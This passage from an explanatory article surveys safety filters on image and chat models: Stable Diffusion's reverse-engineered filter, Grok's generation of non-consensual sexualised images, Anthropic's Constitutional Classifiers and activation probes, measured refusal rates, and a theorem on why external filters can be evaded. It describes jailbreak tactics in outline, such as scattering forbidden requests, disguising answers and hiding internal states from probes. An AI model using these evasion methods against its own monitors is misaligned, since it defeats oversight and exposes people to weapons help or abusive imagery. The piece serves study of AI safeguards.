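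Google's Imagen 4 Fast and the open model Flux Schnell both had average distances from the census of about 0.31, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 had 0.45. All three under-represented Black people. Imagen fell below the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5 per cent. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones, so it would do better on a test of variety than on one of accuracy.

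Mucher and colleagues decline to say which benchmark is right. They point out that about 5 per cent of US lawyers are Black, and that a school might want pictures that reflect this figure or pictures that show pupils a more equal future. An operator who writes a diversity instruction has to make the same choice, because the instruction needs a target.

Adding a word such as "Black" to a prompt changes who appears in the image, but may leave differences in how the generator draws them. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, gave 27 generators prompts that named a person's race or nationality, sex and occupation. In every generator, two automatic measures of attractiveness scored faces from prompts for white people above those from prompts for Black people. The measures could favour white faces, so the researchers also applied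 them to photographs of real people. The gap for the photographs was 0.23 standard deviations on one measure and 0.38 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for the generated faces.

### A fixed rule or a fresh judgment

Rewriting prompts is practical because an operator can write an instruction in an afternoon, apply it to a model someone else owns, and withdraw it if it fails. Retraining takes far longer and can introduce new skews, as OpenAI's filtering did. But testing a replacement instruction also takes time. Even if Gemini's fault lay in its instructions, Google would have needed to check a new version on a wide range of requests before it could safely restore the feature.

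The effect of an instruction also varies with the generator. When *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) asked for diversity in pictures of five occupations, Imagen 4's output changed strongly and DALL·E 3's only a little, while xAI's Grok-2 often overcorrected and produced uniform pictures. An operator who switches models may therefore need to test the instruction again.

The main objection is that a general rule applies to every request, including those it does not suit. Users often cannot see the rule, so someone who receives a strange picture of Vikings cannot tell whether the model misunderstood the request or the operator changed it. Showing users the rewritten prompt would usually settle that question and would take very little effort.

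A system could instead decide for each request which attributes to vary. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that use a language model to interpret the prompt under a hidden system prompt. Their method, FairPro, has the model identify likely stereotypes in each request and write a new system prompt to counter them. If the user asks for a female data engineer, the new system prompt keeps her female but encourages variety in age, ethnicity and appearance.

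The researchers measured bias as the distance from equal shares for every group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for prompts that name only an occupation.

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction made both models slightly more biased. FairPro reduced the bias, though the scores stayed high. It added 5 per cent to Qwen-Image's computing time and 23 per cent to SANA's. Rewriting the user's prompt instead of the system prompt barely helped, with scores of 0.850 and 0.862. In one example, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which specifies nothing about the person.

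Park and colleagues acknowledge that equal shares are not always the right target. Their score counts any other distribution as bias, so it cannot show whether FairPro would avoid adding diversity to a picture of the Founding Fathers.

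## Stable Diffusion and Grok: filters on generated images

Rewriting a prompt can make an unwanted picture less likely, but nobody knows what a generator will draw until it finishes, so many operators also filter the results. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion is easy to study because its code is public. In contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI controlled both the generator and the filters for its chatbot, Grok.

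### How the Stable Diffusion filter works

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. The developers did not document its safety filter, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out from the code how it operates (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

After the generator finishes a picture, CLIP turns it into an embedding. The program then calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and 17 stored ones, each representing a word or phrase for something the filter should block. Each blocked concept has its own threshold, and if any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user receives a black picture.

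The program also compares the picture with three "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to any of them, the program lowers the thresholds for the 17 blocked concepts, which makes the filter stricter.

The numbers in this example are invented, and it has only three blocked concepts:

| Blocked concept | Similarity to the picture | Normal threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
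| A | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With the normal thresholds, the user sees the picture. The similarity to concept B is higher than the thresholds for A and C, but the program compares it only with B's own threshold. If the picture also resembles a special-care concept, B's threshold drops to 0.20 and the user gets a black picture.

The check needs little computing time because CLIP processes the picture once, whereas the generator runs its network at every step. But the check discards the whole picture, even if only a small part is objectionable.

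### Seventeen hidden concepts

The developers published the 17 concepts only as embeddings, so anyone could see how the filter compared pictures with them, but not what they were. Rando and colleagues embedded a long list of likely words and looked for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts stood for depictions of children.

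The list contained nothing about violence or gore, and the filter did not block violent pictures in the researchers' tests, even when the pictures showed children. The special-care concepts made no difference because they only lower the thresholds for sexual content. Adding more embeddings and thresholds would, in principle, easily close this gap. But a developer who built a drawing app for schools could have discovered it only by testing for it.

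The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers accepted this reason as valid but thought the harm from poor documentation outweighed it. They later learned of a plain list in an online repository belonging to LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets. That list had five special-care concepts instead of three, and the repository did not explain that Stable Diffusion used them.

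This filter was therefore harder to inspect than Prasad and colleagues' rating of surface-level control suggests. A developer could see that the filter had replaced a picture and look up the score that triggered the replacement without knowing which concept the score referred to.

The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although none was sexually explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to one of the blocked concepts. Such errors are hard to predict because they depend on what CLIP learned in training.

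People can also deliberately evade filters of this kind.

### How often newer classifiers are wrong

More recent filters often use a classifier trained to recognise harmful pictures instead of a list of embedded words. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with human judgment on 400 generated images. Two people labelled each image as safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion.

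| Filter | Agreement with the human labels | Images misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 59.0% | 164 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 73.5% | 106 |
| Moderation API | 89.2% | about 43 |

The best of the three misclassified about one image in nine. These figures combine false positives with false negatives, so they do not show whether a filter was too strict or too lenient. Stable Diffusion's filter may have scored badly partly because it checks only for sexual content.

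*Going PLACES* (2026) reports that the image classifier ShieldGemma 2 had a false-negative rate of 55.5 per cent on generated images that participants in a project on image safety in the Global South had submitted as harmful. The classifier scores each image for violence, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and the study counted an image as safe if all three scores were below 0.5.

Images that participants had labelled sexually explicit were the hardest to detect, and violent or graphic images were the easiest. Sexually explicit content is one of the classifier's three categories, so harms outside those categories may explain some of the misses but not all of them. Participants may also have had a broader idea of what counts as sexually explicit than the classifier's designers did, in which case changing the definition might help more than changing the threshold.

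Classifiers also disagree with one another. *No Safe Dose* (2026) applied four of them to 1.5 million real photographs from the web. LlavaGuard flagged 0.94 per cent, ShieldGemma 1.07 per cent and Stable Diffusion's filter 1.18 per cent, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.38 per cent. Together they flagged 6.1 per cent.

The combined figure is surprisingly high, since it would have been close to 3.38 per cent if the four classifiers had mostly flagged the same photographs. The separate rates add up to 6.57 per cent, only slightly more than the combined rate, so at least nine in ten of the flagged photographs were flagged by just one classifier. Without human labels, these figures do not show which classifier was right, and the four do not all follow the same rules for flagging. They agreed even less on generated images. An operator who replaces one classifier with another may therefore block a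 largely different set of pictures, even if the share blocked stays about the same.

### Running the generator without the filter

Stable Diffusion's filter is a separate piece of software that checks the picture after the generator has finished. Because Stability AI published the generator's weights, people can run the model on their own computers and leave the filter out, in which case even a perfect filter has no effect. The company cannot force them to use it and will usually not know whether they do. The filter can still prevent accidents on a website whose owner wants to block explicit pictures, but it cannot stop an owner who wants to produce them.

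Stability AI seems to have added the filter late. According to Rando and colleagues, researchers received the model 12 days before the public launch, but their release did not include the filter until three days before the launch. They argue that removing harmful pictures from the training data would probably be more effective than any output filter, because everyone who downloaded the weights would get the benefit. However, such cleaning can skew a model in other ways, as it did with DALL·E 2.

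A court may have to consider how responsible the developer of an open model is for what others do with it. In July 2026 the law firm Lieff Cabraser added Stability AI to a class action against xAI. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI trained its open models on child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies used the models to build apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.

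### Grok's restrictions

xAI runs Grok's image generator on its own servers, so users cannot switch off its filters. The most detailed public account of how those filters failed is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the result of an investigation under Canada's federal privacy law.

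People could use the generator by addressing the @Grok account in a public thread on the social network X, opening a Grok chat inside X, or going to a separate app and website. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to pictures on X that let users edit them, including pictures posted by other people. Within days, users were making sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent.

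Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images, New Estimates Show* that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. It based this estimate on a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the exact number.

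xAI told the commissioner that it already had filters on prompts and outputs before this happened. It had also assessed the risks of Grok in advance, and had rated the occasional generation of sexualised images of real people as a low risk because of those safeguards. The commissioner concluded that the company had not considered what would happen if large numbers of people tried.

xAI and X began to investigate on 28 December, but introduced their main technical restrictions only on 8 January 2026. From then on, according to xAI, the @Grok account would no longer make sexualised images of identifiable people, and only paying users could generate images through it. The standalone app still generated pictures without a subscription the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

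On 14 January xAI extended the restriction on sexualised images to the chat inside X and the standalone service. X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such pictures on X where this is illegal, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

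The first restrictions seem to have had a large effect on the public account. The nonprofit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from around New Year, but in only about 10 per cent on 13 and 14 January. Some of this drop may have come from the limit to paying users, which reduces the number of requests without making the filter more accurate.

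### Tests after the restrictions

From 14 to 16 January, Reuters reporters tested Grok by asking it to make sexualised or humiliating edits to clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In a second test on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43. The rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but with so few requests the drop could be due to chance. Reuters could not determine whether xAI had changed anything between the tests.

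Grok's filters had a harder task than Stable Diffusion's. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). A filter that checks only the finished picture cannot reliably apply that rule, because an explicit picture looks much the same whether or not the person in it exists or has agreed to it.

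The request often contains the missing information, though. In 31 of the 45 cases in the first test, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the picture would be used to degrade the person. A check of the prompt could have stopped those requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests, so it was technically possible to prevent these edits, whether through filters or the models' training.

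X told the Canadian commissioner in March that its measures had cut violations by about half. The commissioner found this hard to interpret because X did not give the original number, so the remaining violations could have been in the hundreds or the millions. xAI provided no figures for the standalone service.

The commissioner's report of 11 June found that both companies had broken the privacy law and had not yet shown that their newer safeguards worked. It recommended suspending the image generator until they could show this. The companies disagreed with the findings and kept the generator running. By then, they had added more measures, including better detection of requests to alter clothing.

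On 12 June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) summarised an investigation by the magazine *Wired*, which had found these deepfakes still online. xAI removed the ones *Wired* had identified. This was partly a separate problem from filtering, since a filter on new pictures does not delete old ones.

### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

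On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, and several of its subsidiaries under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI chatbot Grok*). Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filtering of prompts and outputs, adequate pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and that the companies misled the public about Grok's safety (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

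The company responded that users had deliberately circumvented its safeguards and that classifiers screen every prompt and every output. This does not directly contradict Oregon's allegation, because a classifier can check every picture and still miss many harmful ones, as ShieldGemma 2 did. The company's statement also describes the current system, whereas much of the complaint concerns the system around the turn of the year.

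Oregon also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to a national clearing house, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The increase could reflect more abuse, but the companies began searching more actively for such material on 28 December, so better detection may account for some of it.

The courts have not yet ruled on any of these allegations. According to Popular AI, Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, and Oregon law allows up to $25,000 per wilful violation.

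### Who can change a filter and who can test it

xAI can change Grok's rules for all users within a day because every request goes through its servers. Stability AI can publish a better filter but cannot install it on copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

Outsiders, however, can study Stable Diffusion's filter much more thoroughly. Without needing Stability AI's permission, Rando and colleagues could run it on any picture and see which concept had matched, and they published a tool that lets others do the same.

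The Reuters reporters could only send requests to Grok and count the results. Grok did not fulfil 24 requests, and it described only seven of them as inappropriate. In other cases it did not reply, gave a general error message or produced a picture of someone else. Outsiders cannot tell whether a prompt filter, an output filter, the model itself or a technical fault stopped such a request.

Regulators can demand more information, but their powers have gaps. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. British online safety law generally does not cover pictures that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. Ofcom did open an investigation into X in January, but in October it was still gathering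 evidence and had reached no finding on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

A regulator may not get the figures it needs even when a company answers its questions. When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful images the standalone service had produced, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to count them. The commissioner cannot issue orders, but the companies have agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence of how well their safeguards work, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

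## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering a chat model's text

A language model writes one token at a time, so a text filter can stop an answer partway through, whereas an image filter can only check the finished picture. Anthropic, which develops the Claude chat models, does this with filters called Constitutional Classifiers. It built them to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

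### From written rules to a trained filter

The name comes from the filter's "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the filter should allow and what it should block (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Without rules for what to allow, a classifier could easily learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious.

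The team used these rules to generate training examples. A language model not trained to refuse wrote requests for each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Programs then translated and paraphrased the examples and wrapped them in known kinds of jailbreak, so the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in different forms. The team also added a large pool of harmless text and new attacks written by a model.

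The team used this material to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.02, 0.04, 0.31 and 0.72, the program stops the answer at the fourth token.

To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. Claude itself stays the same.

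### The evaluation of 2025

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report that seemed to succeed had exploited a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

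The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did, so the team built a more practical system and tested it on automated attacks held out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The practical system refused an additional 0.38 per cent of real requests on Claude.ai and needed 23.7 per cent more computation. That is a high running cost for a kind of control that Prasad and colleagues rate as cheap.

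Automated attacks are also easier to defend against than people who learn from each failure. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers looked harmful only when read with the question, which the output classifier never received.

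These tricks also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49.0 per cent. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get a poor answer, but the gap between the two figures suggests that other attacks could weaken the model less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50 per cent more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to monitor every answer.

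To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can afford to be oversensitive. In this version it cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. With the second classifier's cost per exchange as the unit, the average cost was

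1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounted for 77 per cent of that, so it was the obvious place to save more.

### A probe on Claude's internal states

The final version of January 2026 uses a linear probe as its first stage. At each token, the program joins Claude's internal states from all layers into one long list h and calculates

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets the weights w and the number b. The estimated probability of harm, p, is 0.5 when the score z is 0 and 0.88 when z is 2.

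The probe adds little computation because Claude has to compute h anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. Such a simple calculation can work because a model's internal states already separate harmful from harmless queries quite well, as Zheng and colleagues found in their study of safety prompts.

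Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to judge every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared opening. The researchers therefore gave each token t a weight that depends on its score:

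uₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

If three tokens in the dangerous answer score −4, −4 and 2, their weights are about 0.002, 0.002 and 0.995. Training then hardly penalises the probe for rating the first two as harmless. In a harmless answer, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on high-scoring tokens, which discourages false alarms.

The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single outlier would not cause an answer to be flagged. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.2.

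When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reads the exchange. The program then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one, and the result is −0.25, or a probability of 0.44. In tests on recorded attacks, this kind of combination stopped more attacks than either part alone or a pair of text classifiers, because the probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes.

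### Cost, refusals and successful attacks

To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each one and counted the serious weaknesses they found. A weakness was serious if an attack using it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives the computation each filter needs relative to the old design, not relative to running Claude.

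| Design | Relative cost of the filter | Serious weaknesses found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in computation, compares the last design with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the old pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that running the filter on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0 would add roughly 1 per cent to computation, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 system.

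The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic calls it an 87 per cent drop from the original 0.38 per cent. But the old design in the table, which the researchers rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073 per cent. From that baseline, refusals fell by just under a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less.

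The attack tests suggest that the new system is more robust, but this evidence rests on few successful attacks. If the new system were as weak as the old one, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of revealing one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between tests.

### No longer purely surface-level

The probe reads Claude's internal states without changing them, and the system still controls Claude only by stopping its output. But the system is no longer purely surface-level, because the decision to stop depends on those internal states. A company that rents a model through a text interface could not build such a probe. The probe is also specific to one model, so developers cannot simply reuse it on another.

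Using a probe also makes the filter harder to inspect. Anyone can read and object to the rules that Sharma and colleagues published, although those rules show only what the classifiers should do. A probe's score is a weighted sum of many numbers that a reader can't interpret. The concepts in Stable Diffusion's image filter were also hidden, but outsiders could recover them by trying likely words.

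Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) cites research in which attackers disguised internal states from the probes that read them, so this advantage may not last.

The researchers compared filters that check an answer while a Qwen model with 32 billion weights generates it. A text classifier detected 94.8 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of safe ones, while the best probe detected 91.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent. The text classifier also flagged harmful answers earlier, but it needed about 750,000 times as much additional computation as the probe.

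### One million requests

Requests for help with weapons are probably much rarer than 0.05 per cent of all requests, so even with a refusal rate that low, most refusals would be of harmless requests. Suppose that 20 of a million requests are harmful and that the filter stops 19 of them, or 95 per cent. The table shows how the number of harmless requests refused depends on the false-positive rate.

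| False-positive rate | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 19 | 0.5% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 19 | 3.7% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 19 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent, the filter refuses about 26 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. The rate would have to fall to about one in 50,000 for half of the refused requests to be harmful. The true rate for Anthropic's system is somewhat below 0.05 per cent, because the published figure counts all refusals, including justified ones.

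Given these numbers, a single refusal is very weak evidence against a user. A company that closed accounts after one refusal would mostly punish innocent people.

The mistakes are also spread unevenly across subjects. If 1 per cent of the million requests concern chemistry or biology and all 500 false positives are among them, the filter refuses 5 per cent of the requests in those subjects and none elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe tended to flag harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

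### Blocking, rewriting or a weaker model

The simplest response to a flag is to block the answer, but most flagged requests are likely to be harmless. Alternatively, the program can send the request and the draft answer back to a model with instructions to remove anything dangerous and keep the rest, so that a harmless answer still reaches the user after a false alarm.

Guan and colleagues compared the two methods in September 2026 on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Further training on ordinary tasks had largely undone the model's safety training, raising the share of successful jailbreaks from 5.8 to 50.0 per cent. A probe flagged suspicious answers, and the program either replaced them with a fixed refusal or had them rewritten.

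| Response to a flagged answer | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Blocking | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Rewriting | 4.2% | 12.0% |

Both methods stopped most of the attacks. On a test of 250 harmless prompts, blocking added four refusals and rewriting added three, which brought the refusal rates to 12.4 and 12.0 per cent. In the model before its additional training, the two methods produced identical figures.

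Rewriting therefore delivered little of its theoretical advantage here. It also worked less consistently across models, and it needs a second round of generation for each flagged answer. Users also have to wait while the program checks the whole draft, whereas Anthropic's filter can let an answer appear as Claude writes it. The attacks in this study did not adapt to the safeguard, but a determined attacker might try to influence the rewriting step too, since the rewriting model has to read the attacker's text.

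Anthropic's latest models respond in a third way, by passing the request to a weaker model. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. Anthropic can thus sell this model to the public only because of the filters. The current versions keep the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

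When a filter triggers in Fable, a less capable Opus model answers instead. A person with a harmless question still gets a competent answer, and a jailbreak that works on the Opus model yields only what that model can do. Rewriting the draft doesn't limit jailbreaks in this way if the rewriting model is as capable as the one that wrote the draft.

At launch, the filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.05 per cent, because one session can contain many requests and the new filters cover more subjects. They also deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only material that poses little danger.

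The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that users should compare Fable with Opus, not with an unfiltered Mythos, which they would never have received. He considers falling back to Opus in 5 per cent of cases better than using it in all of them, but wants Anthropic to reduce the figure to 1 per cent and then 0.1 per cent. The argument is convincing for most users but weak for biologists, because Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked.

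Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August by rewriting its constitution with advice from experts, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology fell by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for harmful requests that now get through, and says only that the classifier still "generally" responds to harmful content and to research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

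An earlier change had made the cybersecurity filter stricter. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted exports of the two models because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users and then trained a new classifier. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. It maintains that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do.

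Users receive a notice when Fable's cybersecurity filter diverts a request, whereas Grok's users were not always told when its image filters stopped something. Fable 5.1, released in September, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic wrote in its system card that the filters were still more likely to be triggered than those of Opus 5.

### A theorem about filters

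All these figures describe particular filters and attackers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, a filter outside a model cannot guarantee safety.

Their main theorem is about filters on prompts. It makes four assumptions:

- The model is powerful, and its developers cannot be sure that it is safe.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model. Its developer may test the model on any number of prompts, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights and design.
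- The filter accepts nearly all prompts from a varied source of innocent requests, since otherwise it could simply reject everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that anyone can create quickly, but that takes a set amount of computing time to open, with no shortcut. Cryptographers have candidates but no proof that they are secure.

Let G be the source of innocent prompts. The theorem states that there is a model, and a second source G′ whose prompts can make that model produce harmful output, such that for every fast filter

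Pr[filter accepts a prompt from G′] ≈ Pr[filter accepts a prompt from G]

A filter that accepts 99.9 per cent of innocent prompts will therefore also accept about 99.9 per cent of harmful ones. In outline, the proof works because the model runs long enough to solve a puzzle that the filter can't solve in its shorter running time.

Ball and colleagues defend the assumption about speed by pointing out that a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and would itself need a filter. Anthropic's system fits the assumption, since it filters Sonnet 4.5 with a classifier built from the smaller Haiku 4.5.

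The paper extends the result to other filters by changing the assumptions. Some extensions cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. Practically any usable program runs in polynomial time.

| What the filter does | Special condition | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | The model and the attacker share a secret key | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | All polynomial-time filters |
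| Blocks prompts | The model has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption is secure | All polynomial-time filters |
| Blocks answers | The harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise | Time-lock puzzles exist | Efficient filters, even if they run longer than the model |
| Rewrites prompts | The filter makes only certain kinds of edit | Hidden marks in text can survive those edits | Efficient filters |

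The last row means that a filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them has the same problem. The row does not cover the method that Guan and colleagues tested, which rewrites answers.

### Worst cases and actual error rates

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It proves that there is at least one model no fast prompt filter can protect, not that this is true of every model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way. The theorem does not imply that Claude would solve such a puzzle and obey the message inside.

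The result on answers also depends on harm that a filter cannot recognise. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. A checker with the right knowledge can usually recognise detailed instructions for making a weapon once they are in plain text, so the case for filtering answers is stronger for weapons than for harms that appear only after someone has acted on the advice.

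The worst-case theorem does not estimate how often real attackers will succeed, and it is compatible with one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. A filter can still be useful even if it can be broken, particularly if breaking it takes 30 hours, as the only serious attack on the probe system did.

Ball and colleagues answer with a precedent from cryptography. Experts had regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The example shows that a weakness that seems contrived can be exploited in practice, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

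The theorem is more useful as a guide to design. The first Constitutional Classifiers failed in a related way, because they judged a prompt without doing the computation that the model would do on it. The exchange classifier narrows that gap by evaluating the model's response together with the prompt. The probe narrows it further with almost no extra computation, since it uses the results of the model's own computation. The theorem doesn't cover the probe, because it assumes that a filter has no access to the model's internals. This does not prove that the probe is safe, since a model could work out a hidden request without leaving a trace that a simple weighted sum can detect.

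In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a practical counterpart to the theorem. They put filters around a range of current models and gave the filters more and more computation. The share of harmful answers fell at first but levelled off above zero in every case. However, most of the filters used keywords or similar simple rules, so the result is little evidence about trained classifiers such as Anthropic's. The study also used a list of keywords to label answers as harmful, so some of the remaining harm may be labelling errors.

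Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its published error rates also depend on who was attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak against the version with two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme found some, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

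## One knowledge graph applied at three points of image generation

Most of the experiments so far tested one control at a time, so they give little idea of how much a deeper control would add to a surface one. Prasad and colleagues, who rate surface-level control as shallow, ran a more direct test in June 2026. They used one knowledge graph to rewrite prompts, correct pictures late in generation and repair finished pictures. After adding each step, they counted the remaining hateful pictures.

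### One prompt through three steps

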